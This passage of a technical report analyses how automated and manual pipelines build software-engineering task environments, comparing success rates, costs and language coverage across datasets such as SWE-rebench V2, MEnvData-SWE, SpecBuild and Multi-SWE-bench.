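SWE-bench's images averaged about 0.3 GiB per task even before Epoch AI shrank them, because tasks from its 12 repositories share many layers. SWE-rebench V2 has only about nine tasks per repository, so its tasks can share fewer layers.

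Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks as installation recipes without finished images. These tasks needed no new setup work because they come from repositories the agent had already set up. Their pull requests had no linked issue, so a language model wrote the task descriptions. At the same average size as the finished images, images for these tasks would fill roughly another 100 TiB. Users have to build the images themselves, which would take about 5,400 hours for the full set at 2.71 minutes each, and some recipes will stop working as old packages disappear.

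In July 2026, a few months after the release of Badertdinov and colleagues' dataset, Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a copy, found only three of the 32,079 finished images missing from Docker Hub. All three came from one Python project. The check was too early to show how many images will last for years.

Even at 50 cents per job-hour, the builds would have cost about $13,000, less than an engineer's annual salary. A builder with that budget could afford several more attempts at the repositories that failed. The total covers all languages, however, and a few slow C++ projects could account for much of the build time.

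### Go gained ground and Java probably lost it

Python makes up 21.6% of the released tasks and Go 20.6%, followed by JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust. To see which languages lost the most tasks on the way, one can compare this with the candidates that remained after the repository filter:

| Language | Repositories | Candidate tasks | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2,144 | 152,161 | 22.5% |
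| Go | 1,345 | 104,115 | 15.4% |
| TypeScript | 1,300 | 92,292 | 13.6% |
| Java | 795 | 64,805 | 9.6% |
| JavaScript | 915 | 58,349 | 8.6% |
| Rust | 530 | 39,397 | 5.8% |
| C++ | 478 | 35,099 | 5.2% |
| C | 1,193 | 13,608 | 2.0% |

Python's share hardly changed, while Go's rose by about a third, so a Go candidate was about 1.4 times as likely as a Python candidate to end up in the dataset. This agrees with the setup benchmarks, in which Go did at least as well as Python. The comparison is based on more than a thousand repositories in each language.

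Java had about 1.6 times as many candidates as Rust, yet Badertdinov and colleagues list Rust, but not Java, among the leading languages. So Java candidates probably survived less often than Rust ones.

For C and C++, the small number of candidates matters more. The two languages together made up only 7% of the pool before the agent tried to build anything. If their tasks had survived at the average rate, the released set would have about 1,700 C++ tasks and 650 C tasks, compared with roughly 6,900 for Python. Collecting tasks this way would yield few C and C++ environments even if CMake never failed.

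The candidate counts for the 19 listed languages add up to 676,737 tasks from 15,143 repositories, but the funnel has 583,809 tasks from 21,692 repositories at the same step. The list has more tasks but fewer repositories, so a missing row can't explain the difference. The two sets of numbers may come from different versions of the filter. The counts from before the filter do add up to the funnel's 805,598. With those counts, Python starts at 22.9% and Go at 15.3%, so the comparison between the two languages holds either way.

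Different filters make other comparisons harder. Repositories in less common languages need only 10 stars and one closed issue, and C is one of 11 languages for which the list includes every repository. C therefore has more repositories than Java, but they average 11 candidates each, compared with 82 for Java. A low survival rate for C could come from small, neglected projects as much as from autotools and CMake. C++ repositories had to pass the stricter filter, so even comparing C with C++ would be misleading.

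Inclusion in the dataset also doesn't guarantee that a task is good. Badertdinov and colleagues gave seven language models 60 tasks in each of five languages, none of them Java, C or C++. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the seven overall, succeeded in 36% of its attempts at Python tasks and 15% at Go tasks. Six of the seven models did worse on Go than on Python. Go tasks may be harder, but some could also have faulty tests or environments. A failure could have either cause, although the environment must work if a model solves the task.

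The 2018 Java commit, from the web-crawling library crawler-commons, shows how a parsing error can get into the data. Its list of fail-to-pass tests has two entries. One is a whole test class, because Surefire's ordinary output has one line per class. The other is "NO TEST NAME FOUND YET", which isn't a test and is apparently a placeholder left by the log parser. The task may still work, since the placeholder changes from failing to passing along with the class.

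### Why MEnvData-SWE's counts are not success rates

After developing MEnvAgent, Guo and colleagues used it to build a training set called MEnvData-SWE. They drew the tasks from the filtered pool behind MEnvBench, which has 213,766 candidates. The number of environments in the finished set bears little relation to the number of candidates:

| Language | Candidates | Environments in the set | Environments as a share of candidates |
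|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 60,872 | 477 | 0.8% |
| Java | 21,379 | 33 | 0.2% |
| Rust | 13,500 | 769 | 5.7% |
| C++ | 7,227 | 31 | 0.4% |

The last column is based on candidates rather than attempted tasks, so it doesn't measure yield, which is the share of attempted tasks that end as usable environments. Treating it as yield would make Rust appear about seven times as easy as Python and 37 times as easy as Java. On MEnvBench, the same agent did worse on Rust than on Python and only slightly better on Rust than on Java.

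The MEnvBench results give a rough idea of how many attempts the set might have needed. With Gemini, the agent's fail-to-pass rate on Java was 37%, so 33 environments would take

33 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 90 attempts.

The same calculation gives about 440 attempts for C++, 780 for Python and 1,790 for Rust. On these assumptions, the builders attempted 13% of the Rust candidates but 0.4% of the Java ones, and the differences between languages come mostly from how many tasks they chose to attempt.

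The builders might instead have tried all 21,379 Java candidates and failed on nearly every one, although that would be a far worse result than MEnvAgent had on the benchmark. They might also have built many more Java environments and removed them in a later quality check. Only the number of attempts in each language would settle this.

Model fees and build time alone are unlikely to explain the low Java count. At the benchmark's rates, 300 more Java environments would need about $320 in model fees and 1,080 hours of elapsed time, and a cluster could run many of the builds in parallel. The supply of candidates could be a limit for C++, where 300 more environments would use up about 4,300 candidates, more than half of the pool.

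### What people did by hand

People who build benchmarks by hand usually decide in advance how many tasks each language should have. SWE-bench's *multilingual leaderboard* lists 300 tasks from 42 repositories:

| Language | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ruby | 44 |
| Java | 43 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 |
| PHP | 43 |
| Rust | 43 |
| Go | 42 |
| C | 30 |
| C++ | 12 |

C and C++ together have 42 tasks, the same as Go, so the team seems to have treated them as one language when dividing up the total. Because each group has nearly the same number of tasks, the final counts don't show which languages were hard to build. That difficulty appears only in the dropped projects. The team reportedly dropped about 30% of the repositories it considered because they wouldn't build on a local machine or took too long. At that rate, it would have looked at about 60 repositories to keep 42.

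The 30% loss is much lower than the roughly 80% of repositories that failed in SWE-rebench V2. A person can spend a day on a difficult build or choose an easier project, while the SWE-rebench V2 agent had one attempt at each repository. The 30% also combines build failures with slow tests, since a project with a simple build but a two-hour test suite would have failed the same check as one with a missing library.

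Multi-SWE-bench, another benchmark built largely by hand, has 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. A later version, checked by 68 expert annotators, adds Python and brings the total to 2,132. Multi-SWE-bench selected repositories partly by whether they could be made to run, so the projects that were hardest to run were excluded early.

Expert labour on this scale is expensive, but much of it would be necessary in any language, because someone has to judge whether an issue is clear and whether the tests accept every correct solution. Before the release of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, three people rated each of 1,699 Python tasks. The cost of 68 annotators is therefore poor evidence that Maven or CMake adds much expense. Badertdinov and colleagues regard manual checking as the main limit on the size of such benchmarks, so their pipeline uses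 language models for it.

### Easy projects in a hard language

The C and C++ tasks in SWE-bench's multilingual edition come from projects such as jq, a command-line tool for JSON data; Redis, a database; and fmt, a library for formatting text. All three are widely used and need unusually little from the operating system, mostly a compiler and a few common tools. fmt needs no outside library. Redis keeps the source code of the libraries it uses, such as the Lua interpreter, in its own repository. jq relies on one main outside library, Oniguruma, for regular expressions, and includes it as a git submodule.

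The C++ failures in MEnvBench included projects with much heavier requirements, such as MoveIt 2 and Qt6Keychain. Someone who has built environments only for projects like fmt and jq would underestimate how hard C and C++ can be.

Three examples don't prove that C and C++ benchmarks are unrepresentative. Popular C libraries may have few dependencies because the language has no standard package manager and every dependency makes a library harder to adopt. In that case, the pattern arose because the benchmark builder chose popular projects, without rejecting any for being hard to build.

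Researchers could use existing data to test whether a benchmark favors projects that are easy to build. Debian records which packages it needs to build each program it distributes. Researchers could count these packages for the benchmark's C and C++ projects, then for a random sample of projects with similar numbers of stars and recent commits. Clearly fewer dependencies in the benchmark projects would confirm the selection for easy builds.

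Automated pipelines probably select for easy builds more strongly than people do. In SWE-rebench V2, a repository enters the dataset only if a single attempt succeeds in a standard image. Badertdinov and colleagues tell the model that writes these images to include only widely useful system packages. Their example image, for the language Julia, has compilers, CMake, pkg-config and OpenSSL's development files. If a project needs another system package, such as Qt, the agent has to find and install it.

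Python datasets have the same bias. SWE-bench's 12 repositories are popular and mostly easy to install, though matplotlib needs a long list of system packages. But C++ projects vary more in how hard they are to build. Dropping the hardest tenth of Python projects removes some awkward extension modules, whereas keeping only the easiest fifth of C++ projects may exclude most programs with a graphical interface, most robotics software and most game engines.

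Tasks in projects that are easy to build aren't necessarily easy to solve. The SWE-bench team ran SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 300 multilingual tasks, and it resolved 43% of them. Its resolution rate was highest in Rust and lowest in C and C++. The team cautions that the tasks in some languages may simply be harder.

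## Experiments that lower the cost of setup

SWE-rebench V2 drops a repository after one failed attempt, which saves resources but favours projects that build easily. Researchers have tested several ways to set up more repositories or use fewer resources on each. Nearly all raise the overall success rate, but few experiments report results by language, so it is harder to tell whether these methods help C++ and Java more than Python.

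### More attempts by an interactive agent

Badertdinov and colleagues compared two ways of setting up a repository. The first is a fixed pipeline in which a language model reads a short list of files, writes the installation and test commands, and revises them using the error logs. The second is a setup agent that sees the result of each command before choosing the next one.

The test used 103 tasks, each from a different repository, and ten runs per method. All the tasks came from existing benchmarks, so people had already found a working setup for each. An attempt counted as a success only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the manual setup. The table gives the share of repositories for which at least one attempt succeeded:

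| Method and model | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 12.1% | 14.2% | 14.9% | 15.7% |
| Agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 17.4% | 30.5% | 36.9% | 46.1% |
| Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 62.7% |

The agent did better than the pipeline even with a much smaller model. Rerunning the pipeline hardly helped, probably because it reads the same files and makes the same choices each time, while an agent can try a different approach.

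An environment builder has no manual setup to compare with, but can run the fail-to-pass check after each attempt and stop at the first success. With the larger model, one attempt at each of 100 such repositories would produce 27 environments, or one for every 3.7 attempts. Up to two more attempts at each of the 73 failures would add about 17 environments, using up to 8.4 attempts per new environment. Up to seven more at each of the remaining 56 would add about 18, using up to 21 attempts per new environment. At the main pipeline's average of 9 cents per attempt, even these last environments would cost less than $2 each in model fees.

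Badertdinov and colleagues don't break down the results by language, so the experiment can't show whether the extra attempts help more with languages that are harder to set up. Of the 103 repositories, 55 use Python, while C, Rust and Go have five each, Java has four and C++ has two. The best agent succeeded on 62.7%, or about 64 repositories. These could include all 48 of the non-Python repositories, or only about nine if every Python repository succeeded.

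Common causes of failure include incompatible toolchain versions and missing system libraries, both of which are frequent in Java and C++ projects. Another attempt may fix either problem, but other causes, such as a private package registry, will stop every attempt.

### Dividing the work among several agents

SWE-Builder, the setup agent from SWE-Factory, consists of four agents. One explores the repository, another writes the Dockerfile, a third writes the test script, and the fourth analyses the test results. If the tests fail, the fourth agent sends the problem back to the others. The version of RepoLaunch that Fu and colleagues tested has a single agent that picks a base image and runs commands in a container.

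On Multi-Docker-Eval, SWE-Builder succeeded on about 31% of tasks and RepoLaunch on under 9%, averaged over the same models. The difference was larger for the harder projects. Where standard commands were enough to set up the environment, RepoLaunch succeeded on 22% of tasks, a little over half SWE-Builder's rate. On the rest, it succeeded on 5%, less than a fifth of SWE-Builder's rate.

However, RepoLaunch finished the benchmark in about a quarter of the time, so the two systems spent roughly the same time per valid environment. SWE-Builder's advantage is that it gets more environments from the same candidates, which matters most in C and C++, where suitable tasks are scarce.

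MEnvAgent, the system built by Guo and colleagues, also divides the work among several agents. One of them watches the installation as it runs and changes commands that fail, and another decides whether a failed test points to a missing dependency or a wrong test command. Comparing it with SWE-Builder on MEnvBench shows which languages gained from the better design:

| Language | SWE-Builder | MEnvAgent | Gain in points |
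|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 18% | 37% | 19 |
| Python | 44% | 61% | 17 |
| Go | 53% | 61% | 8 |
| Rust | 37% | 43% | 6 |
| C | 18% | 20% | 2 |
| C++ | 6% | 7% | 1 |

These are fail-to-pass rates with Gemini 3 Flash. With Kimi-K2, Java's rate also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28%, but there was no change for C and C++. So the better agent brought Java closer to Python but left C and C++ further behind.

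### Reusing earlier environments

MEnvAgent can also adapt an environment that already works for another version of the same repository. In the notation used earlier, it starts from an existing environment S_sim and looks for a short sequence of extra commands, ΔP, that produces

S_new = δ(S_sim, ΔP),

where S_new has to meet the fail-to-pass criterion. Ideally, the system would choose the S_sim that needs the least work to adapt. It can't know this in advance, so it follows a simple procedure:

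1. It looks for an environment from exactly the same version of the project.
2. If there is none, it takes one from a later version, as close in time as possible.
3. It writes a test script for the new task and runs it in the old environment. If the tests pass, it keeps the environment unchanged.
4. If they fail, an agent reads the error and adds commands, as with the missing `pyrainbird` module in Home Assistant.
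5. If the repair doesn't work either, the system builds from the base image.

Guo and colleagues prefer later environments because newer software usually still supports older dependencies. This assumption works well for Go and Rust, whose compilers accept most old code, but less well for Gradle, since an environment with JDK 17 can't run the Gradle 6.8.3 that an older commit needs.

To measure the effect of reuse, Guo and colleagues first ran MEnvAgent on Python projects with ten tasks per repository. Without reuse, 40.5% of tasks passed, and the average time was 4,283 seconds. Reusing old environments without repairing them raised the pass rate to 52%. Adding the repair step raised it to 59% and brought the average time to 2,314 seconds, 46% less than without reuse.

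They then tested all ten languages, with four repositories and 20 tasks in each:

| Language | Tasks set up by reuse | Pass rate without reuse | Pass rate with reuse | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30% | 60% | 70% | 28% |
| Ruby | 30% | 50% | 65% | 37% |
| TypeScript | 25% | 55% | 60% | 21% |
| Go | 25% | 45% | 55% | 16% |
| Rust | 25% | 50% | 55% | 17% |
| Java | 20% | 40% | 45% | 16% |
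| JavaScript | 20% | 30% | 45% | 26% |
| PHP | 15% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| C++ | 15% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 20% | 10% |

The average pass rate rose from 38.0% to 46.5%, with gains in every language. The rate rose by 10 to 15 points each for Python, Ruby, Go and JavaScript, and by five for Java, Rust and C. With 20 tasks per language, five points is a single task, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The C++ pass rate doubled, but only from two tasks to four.

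These are also pass rates, not fail-to-pass rates. In the main benchmark, most of the C++ tasks that passed on the fixed code also passed on the unfixed code. If the same was true here, only one of the four C++ tasks might have a usable environment.

Reuse probably favours the easier languages, because it needs at least one working environment to start from. If the agent fails on every version of a C++ project, it has nothing to adapt. Python repositories in Guo and colleagues' pool also have far more tasks each than C repositories, so a Python environment can serve many more later tasks.

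### Trying several setups at once

Most setup agents try one approach, wait for it to fail and then try another. Shi and colleagues built SpecBuild, which explores several possibilities in parallel at two levels.

At the strategy level, a language model reads the build files and proposes several routes that differ in base image, runtime version, package manager or how they handle dependencies. For frostdb, the Go database, one route started from Go 1.20 on Alpine Linux and two started from Go 1.19 on different Debian releases. Each route runs in its own container. When an agent on one route judges its environment ready, the system submits that environment and cancels the other routes.

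At the command level, SpecBuild prepares for possible failures. When a route reaches a slow command, such as an installation or a compilation, a model predicts how the command might fail and suggests a repair. SpecBuild then runs the original command in one container, and the repair followed by the same command in another. If the original fails and the repaired version works, the agent continues from the second container.

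The Ruby library rubyzip depended on a package whose C code failed to compile. SpecBuild had already started a second attempt with the system package `zlib1g-dev` installed. It used two such prepared repairs while setting up rubyzip and discarded a third when the original command succeeded. SpecBuild finished setting up frostdb in 11.4 minutes, while the earlier agent took 28.5 minutes over two attempts.

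Running more containers or spending more on the model might have produced the same improvement without any planning. Shi and colleagues therefore tested two controls, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 334 tasks in Multi-Docker-Eval:

| Method | Success rate | Average time | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 22.2% | 57.4 min | $0.014 |
| One agent with a larger budget | 25.1% | 81.3 min | $0.050 |
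| Five independent agents | 24.8% | 52.6 min | $0.058 |
| SpecBuild, routes only | 29.9% | 32.7 min | $0.045 |
| SpecBuild, routes and repairs | 30.8% | 28.0 min | $0.048 |

Neither control performed nearly as well as SpecBuild. Most of the gain in success came from trying different routes, while the prepared repairs mainly saved time. The success rate was already 30.8% with three routes, and more routes added little.

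The result for five independent agents looks surprising beside Badertdinov and colleagues' experiment, where going from one attempt to five nearly doubled the success rate. The two experiments used different models and repositories, and they also scored the attempts differently. Badertdinov and colleagues counted a repository as successful if any attempt worked, while Shi and colleagues took the first environment that an agent submitted, even if it was wrong and another agent would have found a valid one. A builder who has the maintainer's fix can run the fail-to-pass check on each submission before cancelling the other routes, which might raise SpecBuild's success rate too.

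SpecBuild takes less time than the single agent, but it doesn't necessarily use less computing. It planned an average of 2.87 routes per task. If all of them ran for the full 28 minutes, each task used about 80 container-minutes, compared with 57 for the single agent. Dividing by the success rates gives about 260 container-minutes per valid environment for both methods. This estimate leaves out the extra containers for repairs and the routes that stopped early. SpecBuild is therefore most useful to someone who needs results quickly or has few candidate repositories. Someone with plenty of Python repositories and a fixed number of machines might do just as well with the single agent.

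Shi and colleagues found smaller gains for C++, Java and Rust. They explain that Go, Python and JavaScript projects have only a few plausible setups, so a handful of routes is likely to include the right one. C++, Java and Rust projects depend more on system libraries and particular compiler versions, which are hard to infer from the repository. If none of the routes includes a required library, they all fail in the same way.

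The explanation is plausible, but Shi and colleagues don't test it separately, and they show the results by language only in a scatter plot. Their hardware may also have contributed, since all the experiments ran on one server with 128 GiB of memory, and compiling a large C++ project on several routes at once could use much of that.

### Stronger models

Shi and colleagues also ran each system with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every system did much better, but the model fees rose even faster:

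| System | Success, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Success, GPT-5.5 | Model cost per valid environment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Model cost per valid environment, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoLaunch | 11.1% | 23.4% | $0.32 | $18.27 |
| SWE-Builder | 18.0% | 32.3% | $0.09 | $4.46 |
| MEnvAgent | 24.5% | 46.4% | $0.16 | $2.11 |
| SpecBuild | 30.8% | 58.4% | $0.16 | $5.34 |

The cost per valid environment is the average fee per task divided by the success rate. With GPT-5.5, SpecBuild costs more than twice as much per environment as MEnvAgent but succeeds on 12 more tasks per 100. Each additional environment costs about $18 in model fees, which is cheap compared with an hour of an engineer's time. A builder could also try the cheaper model first and use GPT-5.5 only on the tasks it fails.

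Scores from different studies are hard to combine, even on the same benchmark. Fu and colleagues reported 37.7% for SWE-Builder with DeepSeek-V3.1, while Shi and colleagues' run with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 18.0%. Differences in time limits, hardware and model size may all have contributed, so the drop doesn't show that newer models are worse at this work.

To see which languages benefit from a stronger model, one has to use older results. Fu and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 with SWE-Builder. These are the fail-to-pass rates for the weakest and the strongest overall:

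| Language | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 8% | 42% | 34 |
| Python | 15% | 48% | 32 |
| JavaScript | 18% | 46% | 28 |
| Ruby | 25% | 52% | 27 |
| C | 15% | 33% | 18 |
| C++ | 2% | 19% | 17 |
| Rust | 9% | 21% | 12 |
| Go | 47% | 58% | 11 |
| Java | 9% | 14% | 6 |

The stronger model raised success rates by the most percentage points in languages whose projects usually need little compiling. C++ gained only half as many points as Python, but its success rate rose more than eightfold, compared with about threefold for Python. If both models cost the same per task, the cost of a valid environment would therefore have fallen by a larger proportion for C++, though Python environments would still have been far cheaper.

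The ranking differs in Guo and colleagues' results. When they replaced Kimi-K2 with Gemini 3 Flash in MEnvAgent, Rust gained ten points, Java nine, Python eight and C seven, while C++ stayed at 7%. The share of Java tasks that failed during installation also fell by nearly half. Java's small gain in Fu and colleagues' test may reflect the choice of repositories.

Fu and colleagues concluded that stronger models write better test scripts but are hardly better at getting the image to build. This is probably less true of newer models. SWE-Builder failed to submit any environment for 66% of the tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 39% with GPT-5.5. In Fu and colleagues' data, most failures of this kind were caused by failed image builds, so GPT-5.5 probably avoided some of the build failures that occurred with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

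A model trained on records of earlier setups to predict failures and repairs could also help, as Shi and colleagues suggest. Large pipelines already produce many such records. For example, SWE-rebench V2's agent took an average of about 25 steps on each repository it tried. But the successful records would mostly come from projects that were easy to set up, so the model might again learn more about Python and Go than about C++.

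### Many tasks from one image

Builders can also get more tasks from each working environment. According to Badertdinov and colleagues, SWE-smith does this for Python by adding bugs to a working repository for a model to repair. The tasks all start from the same snapshot, so they can share its image.

*SWE-Hub* extends this approach to other languages. Its environment agent installs the dependencies and builds the project, and its test agent finds the test command. If the test tool has no suitable report format, the test agent writes a small program to convert the tool's output. The system then saves the image and runs the test command again in a fresh container before accepting it.

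To add bugs, the system uses tree-sitter, a parser that works for many languages. A configuration file for each language describes which pieces of code to change and how, such as swapping the two sides of a subtraction. The system runs the tests with and without each change. If E is the environment and R(P, E)[t] is the result of test t after applying patch P, the tests that detect a bug are

T_P2F = {t : R(∅, E)[t] = pass and R(P_bug, E)[t] = fail},

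where ∅ means no patch. The system keeps the bug if this set contains at least one test.

In compiled languages, a change can stop the code from compiling. If the harness counts the missing test results as failures, it records every test that used to pass as broken by the change. A builder who wants realistic bugs must therefore also check that the changed code compiles.

Sharing an image across tasks makes a difficult setup matter less. At the rates from MEnvBench, a valid C++ environment takes about 24 hours to set up and a Python one takes 1.2 hours. If each supports 100 tasks, setup comes to 14 minutes per C++ task and less than a minute per Python task. C++ still takes 20 times as long, but the difference per task falls from nearly 23 hours to under 14 minutes.

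This calculation covers only setup. The system must still compile and test each new bug, including those it rejects, and these steps are also slower for C++. SWE-Hub can keep containers ready with the repository and common tools loaded, which saves the most time for projects that take long to prepare.

Injected bugs are also limited as training material because they usually affect one function or file, whereas real bugs often involve several parts of a program. SWE-Hub has a separate agent that creates bugs across modules. SWE-Hub can also remove whole parts of a program and have a coding agent write them again from a description.

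Badertdinov and colleagues reuse their setups with real changes instead. Their additional 120,000 tasks raise the average number of tasks per repository from nine to about 42. If the setup agent's $1,900 in model fees covers both sets, the fees come to just over 1 cent per task instead of 6. The saving is mainly in these fees, because each task starts from its own commit and still needs its own build.

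The descriptions of these additional tasks are less reliable because a language model wrote them after seeing the solution. In a check of 509 descriptions written this way, another model judged that 23% revealed some details of the solution and 2.4% gave it away explicitly.

Both methods work only with repositories that have already been set up. If a pipeline has 200 Python repositories and five C++ ones, adding 100 bugs to each repository leaves the ratio of Python to C++ unchanged. A builder who wants more C++ tasks can make more from each C++ repository, but they will all come from the same five projects.

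### More machines and the maintainers' own build instructions

Guo and colleagues went from running 15 builds at a time to more than 1,000 by moving to a cluster. This shortens the wait but not the total computing time, so the cost per environment doesn't fall. At the benchmark's average of 3,808 seconds per task with Gemini, 1,000 tasks take about 70 hours when 15 run at once. If all 1,000 run at once without slowing one another down, they finish within the three-hour limit.

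A cluster can still help C++ in particular if the builder gives large projects more memory. SWE-Hub uses Kubernetes, which runs containers on many machines, and sets processor and memory limits for each job, so small Python projects could keep a low limit.

Another source of help is already in many repositories. Maintainers often use continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests the project after every change, and they keep its instructions in a file. For the recipe manager, the main part of that file could look like this:

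```yaml
runs-on: ubuntu-22.04
steps:
  - uses: actions/checkout@v4
  - run: sudo apt-get update && sudo apt-get install -y libxml2-dev
  - run: cmake -B build && cmake --build build
  - run: ctest --test-dir build
```

A project's CI file gives the operating system, the system packages to install and the test command. In a Python project, it may add little to `requirements.txt`, but in a C++ project it may be the only place that lists the system packages. Reading the CI file could therefore help more with languages that are harder to set up than with Python.

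Setup agents already use these files. Badertdinov and colleagues tell their agent to prefer commands from the documentation or CI files over guessing, SpecBuild reads the CI test commands before it plans its routes, and SWE-Hub's test agent looks for test commands in these files. But neither Badertdinov and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues compare results with and without the files, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

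A CI file also doesn't list everything a build needs. GitHub's Ubuntu machines come with compilers, CMake and many libraries, so maintainers don't have to list them, and the same commands can fail in a bare container. Some files refer to passwords or services that only the maintainers can use. For an old commit, the builder should use the CI file from that commit, since the current one may install packages for a later version of the project.

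## How far the cost explains which languages are covered

Builders did not add languages in order of cost. C++ environments cost many times as much as Python ones, even with good setup agents, while Go and Ruby environments cost about the same as Python's. If builders had chosen by cost, Go and Ruby would have joined Python in the early sets, and C++ would have come last.

### Which languages each set contains

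The table lists the main sets of training environments by release date. Badertdinov and colleagues describe SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and the first SWE-rebench as Python sets, and R2E-Gym also uses Python. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, presents a hand-built benchmark and a larger training set, Multi-SWE-RL, which did not go through the final human check.

| Set | Released | Languages | Size and known shares |
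|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | Python only, by design | Python 100% |
| R2E-Gym | April 2025 | Python only, by design | Python 100% |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | Python only, by design | Python 100% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | April 2025 | 7, without Python | 4,723 tasks from 76 repositories |
| SWE-rebench | May 2025 | Python only, by design | Python 100% |
| SWE-Bench++ | December 2025 | 11 | 11,133 tasks from 3,971 repositories |
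| SWE-Hub | February 2026 | Several | A production system without a released set |
| MEnvData-SWE | 2026 | 10 | 3,005 tasks: Rust 26%, Python 16%, Java 1%, C++ 1% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 2026 | 20 | 32,079 tasks: Python 21.6%, Go 20.6% |

SWE-Gym is Python-only by design, so it contains no record of failed attempts to build projects in other languages. Go's absence doesn't show that Go projects failed to build, though SWE-Gym's creators may have expected other languages to take too much work.

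The first set in the table to go beyond Python included C and C++ but left out Ruby. Among benchmarks, a Java version of SWE-bench appeared in August 2024, more than half a year before Multi-SWE-bench added Go, even though Java environments take about three times as long to build as Python ones. SWE-PolyBench, another benchmark from April 2025, covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, but not Go or Ruby.

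### The three steps of the cost explanation

According to the cost explanation, builders have limited budgets, so they choose languages with a lower cost per valid environment.

The first step has strong support, and SWE-Bench++ adds to it. Wang and colleagues tried to build environments for 137,048 pull requests and read their test results. They succeeded with about 40% of the pull requests in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and 38% in Ruby and PHP. The rate was 27% for Java, 19% for Rust and about 10% for C++, C# and C. A builder would need about four times as many C++ pull requests as Python ones to get the same number of environments.

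The people who build these task sets also confirm the second step. The ByteDance researchers needed about a year to produce the 1,632 tasks in *Multi-SWE-bench*, and they asked volunteers to help build more. Badertdinov and colleagues write that building environments "scales poorly across programming languages" because build systems, dependency managers and test runners differ. To save money, they gave each repository only one setup attempt. In *SWE-Hub*, the Qianfan Team write that reproducing even one project often requires an expert to debug the environment by hand.

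These statements come from teams presenting multilingual systems, who have some interest in stressing how hard the problem was before. The teams are also explaining why other people's datasets cover only Python. Better evidence would come from a team that built a Python-only dataset and said it had considered Go or Java but rejected it because the environments would take too much work to build.

The third step is the weakest. Badertdinov and colleagues saved money by filtering repositories more strictly in the large languages, including Python, rather than by covering fewer languages.

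Wang and colleagues' figures also suggest that builders don't always avoid languages whose environments are hard to build. Six of the 11 languages had success rates of at least 38%, but the overall rate was only 20.8%. If the rates and the total cover the same pull requests, those six languages supplied at most about 40% of them, and Java, Rust, C++, C# and C supplied the rest. Turing, the company where Wang and colleagues work, apparently made most of its attempts in the five languages where attempts fail most often.

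### Python's larger supply of tasks

Python may simply have more suitable history. Guo and colleagues found more suitable pull requests in Python than in any other language. Multiplying each language's candidates by MEnvAgent's fail-to-pass rate with Gemini gives a rough estimate of the set a builder would get by trying every candidate once:

| Language | Share of candidates | Share of resulting environments |
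|---|---|---|
| Python | 28% | 36% |
| TypeScript | 20% | 14% |
| Go | 19% | 24% |
| Java | 10% | 8% |
| JavaScript | 6% | 6% |
| Rust | 6% | 6% |
| PHP | 4% | 3% |
| C++ | 3% | 0.5% |
| Ruby | 2% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 0.4% |

Based on supply alone, Python would make up 28% of the set, and differences in setup success would raise its share to 36%. Go would still make up almost a quarter, so supply and setup success together can't explain a set that contains only Python. Badertdinov and colleagues separately counted about two-thirds as many candidates for Go as for Python. Setup difficulty matters most for C++, whose share falls from 3% to 0.5%.

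Go and Ruby help to separate the two explanations. If cost explains coverage, builders should include both languages. If supply does, they should include Go but might skip Ruby, which has only 3,625 candidates, 6% of Python's number. Ruby would add little to a set of tens of thousands of tasks, but at a success rate of 59% its candidates would yield about 2,100 environments, nearly enough for a set the size of SWE-bench.

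A tight budget was little reason to avoid Go. At the rates in MEnvBench, replacing half the tasks in a Python set with Go tasks would increase building time by about 13% and slightly reduce model fees. These rates come from recent setup agents. The early builders worked by hand or with simpler scripts, so they may have spent different amounts of time and money, but Go already had standard commands for downloading dependencies and running tests.

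### Copied formats and Python tools

Early builders could reuse SWE-bench's task format, log parsers and installation recipes, all written for Python. Adding a second language meant new base images, parsers and test commands, even if projects in that language were easy to build. Builders do this work once per language, and Go requires it as much as Java does. The Qianfan Team moved such details into configuration files so that each new language would need less work.

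If builders copy formats, later sets should also copy the language list of an influential multilingual benchmark, including its expensive languages. Something like this seems to have happened with SWE-bench's multilingual edition, which covers nine languages if JavaScript and TypeScript count separately. MEnvBench covers the same nine plus Python, and SWE-Bench++ covers those ten plus C#. A builder who wanted only to save money would have dropped C and C++. But these are all popular languages, so the teams could also have chosen similar lists independently.

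Coding agents were also designed around Python. The ByteDance researchers had to modify three of them before they could test other languages:

- Agentless shortened each file to an outline of its classes and functions. This was hard to do in some languages, so the researchers gave the model whole files instead.
- SWE-agent could leave compiled files among an agent's changes in C and C++, which interfered with applying the patch.
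- OpenHands turned tabs into spaces when it displayed a patch, which made the patch unusable. This mattered particularly in Go, where programmers normally indent code with tabs.

If tools were the main obstacle, a language should appear in more sets once agents support it, even if its projects are no easier to build. Multi-SWE-bench fits this prediction only loosely, because its researchers adapted the agents and built the environments in the same project. One team adapted the agents for seven languages, so tools might explain why a language is added late but are unlikely to explain why it stays absent.

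Agents' poor performance in some languages may also have discouraged people from building environments for them, because training by trial and error needs some successful attempts. With OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but only 7% of the Go tasks and 15% of the C++ tasks in Multi-SWE-bench. The low rate on Go can't be due to the difficulty of setting up environments, since the environments already worked and the agent did better on C++.

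### Python benchmarks as the target

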